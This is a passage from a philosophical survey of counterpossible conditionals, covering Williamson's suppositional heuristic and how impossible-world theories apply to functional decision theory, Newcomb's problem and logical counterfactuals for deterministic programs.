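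Kocurek and Jerzak prove that this proposal validates the same inferences as models whose impossible worlds assign truth values freely, so it doesn't produce a stronger logic. In those models, counterfactuals obey no special laws. The proposal does, however, add an account of where false counterlogicals come from.

The account could be used alongside classical models. Kocurek and Jerzak suggest using changes of meaning for counterlogicals and impossible worlds for suppositions like "water is hydrogen peroxide", and the models of French and colleagues are suited to the latter. Kocurek and Jerzak's argument also supports the quasi-vacuist theories, since they find it hard to deny that everything follows from a contradiction when "and" and "not" have their classical meanings. But they are drawn to a more radical view, on which every impossible world is a possible world under a different description.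 Supposing that water is hydrogen peroxide would then mean imagining lakes full of hydrogen peroxide and calling it "water". If that is right, the worlds outside R(x) are unnecessary.

### Are any counterpossibles in English false?

Even if false counterpossibles are compatible with classical logic, English may not contain any. Williamson thinks it doesn't, and that some counterpossibles seem false because we rely on a heuristic, a quick and usually unconscious rule that works in most cases. On his account, as Torza (2026) describes it in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, we judge a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and then judging its consequent. We don't accept two incompatible claims under one supposition, so once we accept "if A were so, C would be so", we reject "if A were so, C would not be so".

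The heuristic works well when A is possible. When A is impossible, Williamson holds that both conditionals are true, so the heuristic makes us reject a truth. On his view, we accept that the sick children would not have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, and so wrongly reject the claim that they would have cared. He compares this to rejecting "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but is true if there are no dolphins in Oxford. Berto and colleagues reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, that there are no circumstances where the antecedent of a counterpossible is true.

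Williamson also argues that the nonvacuist's examples of false counterpossibles no longer seem false when we think them through. Suppose someone asks me for the sum of 5 and 7 and I answer 11. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right" seems false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. So if I had given 0 right answers, I would have given 1. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument works only if we hold the usual facts about subtraction fixed, and that the supposition calls those facts into question too.

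They also argue that the heuristic makes wrong predictions. It implies that people won't accept both sentences about rain, and it can't explain why people would reject both sentences about Tuesday. We also don't seem to need the heuristic in Hobbes's case. We can imagine him squaring the circle in secret, notice that the children don't care, and reject the claim that they would have cared, without first considering its opposite. These replies are reasonable, but they rest on philosophers' intuitions about very odd sentences, which a vacuist may not share.

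Torza finds a problem inside Williamson's own views. Williamson says that something is necessary if it would be the case whatever were the case. Suppose we use this to judge whether Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus:

1. We accept "if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would not be Phosphorus".
2. By the heuristic, we reject "if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would be Phosphorus".
3. So there is something such that, if it were the case, Hesperus would not be Phosphorus, and we conclude that the identity is not necessary.

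The same reasoning applies to every necessary truth, so it wrongly implies that we never judge anything to be necessary. Torza blames the assumption that we never accept incompatible claims under one supposition. But if we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. Torza proposes that we reject incompatible claims only when the supposition is consistent. If so, the heuristic needn't mislead us about counterpossibles, whether or not vacuism is true.

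If "consistent" means free of logical contradiction, then "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is consistent and the problem remains. If it means possible, people need to be able to tell what is possible before they use the heuristic, but Williamson wanted counterfactuals to explain how we know what is possible. A vacuist who accepts the repair also needs a new explanation of why it seems false that the children would have cared.

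In all four classical theories, a conceivable supposition selects at least one world, so ψ and ¬ψ never both follow from it. The heuristic is therefore safe for every conceivable supposition, including impossible ones. That fits the ordinary judgement about Hobbes, though a vacuist will reject the assumption behind it.

Torza mentions that dropping either explosion or closure from the logic would stop Williamson's definition of necessity from leading to vacuism. The two "Necessary" theories keep explosion, closure and the definition, and avoid vacuism by giving up φ □→ φ for impossible suppositions. As a result, "if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would be Phosphorus" is true on these theories. Most people would reject that sentence, so anyone who defends the theories also has to explain why a true counterpossible seems false.

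## Can these theories say what would follow if an algorithm chose differently?

The code and input of a deterministic program fix its output, just as the laws of addition fix what a working calculator displays for 6288 + 1048. The output is therefore a mathematical fact, and a program that outputs one action could not have output another. But we usually evaluate an action by asking what would happen if the agent took it. For a deterministic program, that question has an impossible antecedent for every action except the one the program outputs.

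Decision theorists call claims about what would follow if an algorithm chose differently logical counterfactuals. Despite the name, what they suppose need not deny a law of logic. Supposing that a program outputs something else is more like supposing that 13 has 2 and 6 as factors, which the classical models can handle. People seem able to reason this way. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equaled NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP are different.

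### Graphs and proof searches

Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from a game in which two identical deterministic programs each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Neither program's action causes the other's, so each program treats the other's chance of cooperating as a fixed number p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so both programs defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs can't give different outputs, so neither could have got the 3 points that make defecting look attractive. Soares and Fallenstein want to ask instead what would happen if the algorithm both programs run had a different output.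 They describe two ways to make this question precise, but think neither is satisfactory.

One approach is to draw a graph with a node for the algorithm and arrows from it to both programs' actions. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node to that action and follows the arrows. This gives the right answer once the graph exists, but nobody has a general method for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when someone has disguised it or written it in another programming language. It would also need to know how a change in its output affects algorithms that are only similar to it, or that rely on a rough model of it.

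The other way is to search for proofs. For each outcome, from best to worst, the search goes through the actions. It returns the first action for which Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if the program outputs this action, this outcome results". In the game above, neither action provably leads to 3 points, but cooperating provably leads to 2, so the search returns "cooperate".

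The "if" here is that of elementary logic, so a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. Suppose a program always outputs Low, and the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the search tries Med before High, it wrongly returns Med as the best action. Vacuism has the same problem.

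The search does work when the program it evaluates is the search itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the search never returns some action. Peano arithmetic would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The search would therefore return either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Since the program takes the action that the search returns, it actually gets the best outcome.

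This doesn't help when outcomes depend on chance. An agent would then need the probability of each outcome given that the program outputs a certain action. If the program doesn't output that action, the condition has probability zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability requires dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask "Which laws of logic, precisely, are violated" when an algorithm outputs something it doesn't output, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a longer version of the paper, but they aren't sure that the question has an answer.

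### Functional decision theory and its missing part

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build a general theory on the same idea. In their theory, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results. Their main example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

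Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. If the sum had a different answer, both would display it. Likewise, if the agent's function had output "take both", the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

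Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such counterpossibles, and call this the "main drawback" of their theory relative to causal decision theory. Ideally, they would define an operation that takes a false mathematical claim and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to do this, so they use the graph approach and assume that the agent already has its hardest part, a graph showing how a change in one mathematical fact would affect everything else. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to change together.

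Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how predictions depend on its output. This is reason to expect useful methods, but it doesn't explain what makes the methods' answers correct.

### Does the theory need counterpossibles at all?

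Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that functional decision theory usually doesn't need conditionals with impossible antecedents. "If my algorithm output 'take both'" can be about whichever algorithm I happen to run, and this supposition is possible because I could have run a different one. It is impossible only if "my algorithm" refers to one particular mathematical function. Kocurek thinks the first reading is enough for the theory's usual recommendations, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The second reading matters only to agents who are certain which function they run. Few people are, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

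Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that the agent would still have to imagine predictors of its actual function making different predictions. The objection seems wrong for Newcomb's problem, because if the agent had used a different function, a predictor who studies the agent would have studied that function instead. The objection is stronger for the two identical programs. If one had run a different algorithm, the other might still have run the original, particularly if different people wrote them independently.

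Kocurek's principle of Counterfactual Robustness, which applies to agents who know their algorithm, implies that even if the agent's algorithm output something else, the agent would still be running the same function. Kocurek notes that this violates Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility. The agent could run some algorithm that takes both boxes, but under the principle, supposing that it does leads to impossible worlds where its actual function takes both.

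All four classical theories include the Strangeness of Impossibility, so they conflict with Counterfactual Robustness whenever the agent could have run another algorithm. They imply that if the agent's algorithm, whichever it is, had output "take both", the agent would have had a different algorithm. To ask in these theories what would follow if the agent's actual algorithm had output "take both", one has to name the function in the antecedent.

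The classical theories do avoid one problem with impossible suppositions. Functional decision theory needs probabilities for what would happen under a supposition, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that impossible suppositions would violate the laws of probability. If we suppose that A is both true and not true, A and "not A" both get probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies by distinguishing the theorist's "not" from the agent's and treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, as Kocurek and Jerzak do. The classical theories don't need this change of meaning. If we spread probabilities over the worlds that a conceivable supposition selects, the probabilities obey the usual laws because those worlds are classical.

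Kocurek does not mention French, Girard and Ripley. The worked examples below, which apply their theories to decisions, are illustrations and do not come from the literature.

### Newcomb's problem in four worlds

Suppose that the agent is a deterministic program that in fact takes one box, and that the predictor is another program that never makes mistakes. There are four worlds to consider:

| World | Boxes taken | Opaque box | Payoff |
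|---|---|---|---|
| a (actual) | one | full | $1,000,000 |
| b | one | empty | $0 |
| c | both | full | $1,001,000 |
| d | both | empty | $1,000 |

The program's output and the prediction are both mathematical facts, so let each world be possible only from itself. The proposition that the program takes both boxes is {c, d}, which is impossible at a but conceivable. The next table shows which worlds S can select when someone at a supposes it.

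| Theory | S(a, {c, d}) | What taking both boxes would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuism | ∅ | any amount you like |
| Both "Necessary" theories | {a} | $1,000,000 |
| Both "Successful" theories | {c}, {d} or {c, d} | $1,001,000, $1,000, or one of the two |

All of these theories imply that taking one box would pay $1,000,000, because that supposition is true at a and selects only a. They give different results for taking both boxes.

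Vacuism makes it true that taking both boxes would pay $1,000, that it would pay $1,001,000, and that it would pay a billion dollars, so an agent can't use these claims to rank the options.

In the "Necessary" theories, S has to select a, the only world possible from a, so taking both boxes would pay the same as taking one. If the program had chosen badly and d were the actual world, taking one box would pay $1,000, the same as taking both. On these theories, no choice in the example is ever better than another. Letting the predictor make mistakes doesn't help much. If b is also possible from a, S may select b, but it still can't select c or d, the only worlds where the program takes both boxes.

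The "Successful" theories give sensible answers, but too many of them. Here is a recipe for selection functions that satisfy Successful-Quasi-Vacuism in this example:

1. If x is in X, let S(x, X) = {x}.
2. If X is empty, let S(x, X) be empty.
3. Otherwise, let S(x, X) be any non-empty part of X.

Functions built this way pass the same checks as the theory's two-world model. The third step does not determine S(a, {c, d}). If S selects d, taking both boxes would pay $1,000, and taking one box is better. If S selects c, taking both would pay $1,001,000, and taking both is better. If S selects both worlds, the agent also needs to know how probable each one is.

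So Successful-Quasi-Vacuism is consistent with the recommendations of functional decision theory and with those of causal decision theory. The two sides disagree about which worlds S should select. Levinstein and Soares want all instances of a function to change together. One could require this by having S select only worlds where the prediction matches the program's output, which rules out c. A causal decision theorist would instead hold the contents of the box fixed, which rules out d.

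Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, show what a more general rule for S could look like. (This is Timothy L. Williamson, not the vacuist Timothy Williamson.) They discuss a scientist who is almost certain that some deterministic laws hold and has to endorse or deny them in a paper. On Lewis's account, if she had acted differently, a small miracle would have broken the laws. Causal decision theory then permits her to deny laws she is almost certain of. Williamson and Sandgren's main solution is to select impossible worlds where she acts differently although the laws and the past are the same, and where as few other impossible things as possible happen.

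They have to reject the Strangeness of Impossibility, because the scientist could have acted differently in a possible world with other laws. This conflict doesn't arise in the four-world example, where taking both boxes is impossible. The predictor filled the box in the past, so a rule that holds the past fixed selects c. That suits Williamson and Sandgren, who defend causal decision theory. A functional decision theorist needs a different rule.

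### Which part of arithmetic fails?

Such a rule is hard to state because a program's output depends on arithmetic. The four-world model hides this by treating "the program takes both boxes" as a sentence with no internal structure.

Robinson arithmetic is a set of seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It is too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x. But if a program halts, Robinson arithmetic proves what it outputs and refutes every other output, given a standard way of describing programs with numbers. So if the program outputs something else in a world that obeys classical logic in full, including the logic of "all" and "some", at least one of the seven axioms is false there.

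In a classical model where an algorithm outputs something different, a law of arithmetic fails and every law of logic holds. This partly answers Soares and Fallenstein's question, but none of the four theories determines which law of arithmetic fails, or for which numbers.

A toy version of Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. The program computes 1 + 1 and takes one box if the answer is 2, and both boxes otherwise. The predictor has a different design. It computes 2 × 1 and fills the opaque box if the answer is 2, and leaves it empty otherwise. Two of the axioms guarantee that 1 + 1 = 2:

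- x + 0 = x.
- x plus the number after y is the number after x + y.

By the second axiom, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. By the first, 1 + 0 is 1, and the number after 1 is 2. For the program to take both boxes, one of these axioms has to fail. Suppose that the first one fails and the other six are true. This can happen in at least two ways:

- **It fails only for 1, so that 1 + 0 = 2.** Then 1 + 1 = 3, and the program takes both boxes. The axioms for multiplication reduce 2 × 1 to 0 + 2, which is still 2. The predictor fills the box, and the program gets $1,001,000.
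- **It fails for every number, so that x + 0 is always the number after x.** Then 1 + 1 = 3 again, but 0 + 2 = 3 as well. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the program gets $1,000.

Each world is free of contradictions and breaks a single axiom, and the "Successful" theories allow S to select either. If we prefer worlds with fewer impossible facts, we will probably select the first, which gives the answer that functional decision theorists reject. In the second world, the program and the predictor still match, but every sum is wrong, so adding the empty box's $0 to $1,000 would give $1,001.

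If the predictor had computed 1 + 1 itself, it would have got 3 in both worlds, because an expression has only one value at a classical world. So exact copies of a computation do give the same output at a classical world, as functional decision theory requires. The difficulty is with predictors that get the same answers by other methods, like the calculators of different designs.

In French and colleagues' models, one can treat every claim about numbers as a basic sentence. The program's output could then change while the axioms stayed true, but nothing would follow about the predictor's output, which the agent needs to know.

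### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on these problems, argues that decision theory should avoid logical counterfactuals altogether. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. Taylor argues that a world where A outputs Y would be incoherent, so we can't reason about it for long without reaching a contradiction. Taylor avoids the impossible world by saying that if the robot had taken action Y, it would have had different code, and it would have seen that code when it looked.

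The charge of incoherence is too strong if impossible worlds can be classical. A world where x + 0 = x fails contains no contradiction, so we can reason about it indefinitely if we stop relying on that axiom. But the four classical theories support Taylor's alternative when we suppose only that the robot takes action Y. This supposition is possible because the robot could have had other code, so it selects only possible worlds, where A still outputs X and the robot runs a different algorithm.

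The best objection to the alternative comes from Abram Demski, who doubts that such worlds are a good guide to decisions. Suppose a program has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to consider worlds where its code makes it go right despite that experience. Those worlds may be very unlike ours, and going right may usually yield 100 in them. The program would then go right and get 5. Taylor replies that supposing a perfect optimiser goes right is even stranger, and that it is more natural to conclude that the program isn't one. Perhaps we should infer that if we saw it go right, but this doesn't explain why the rewards in those strange worlds should affect what the program does in ours.

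Taylor accepts that one version of the proposal changes the code as little as possible, so the robot runs a copy of A with an exception for this one situation. This makes Demski's example less troubling, because the rest of the world can stay much as it is. But it gives the wrong result for Soares and Fallenstein's two identical programs. Suppose both in fact cooperate. If we change the code of only one, the other still cooperates, and the changed program would get 3 points by defecting. To get the answer Soares and Fallenstein want, we would have to change the other program's code too, even though changing the first program's code doesn't cause the other's to change.
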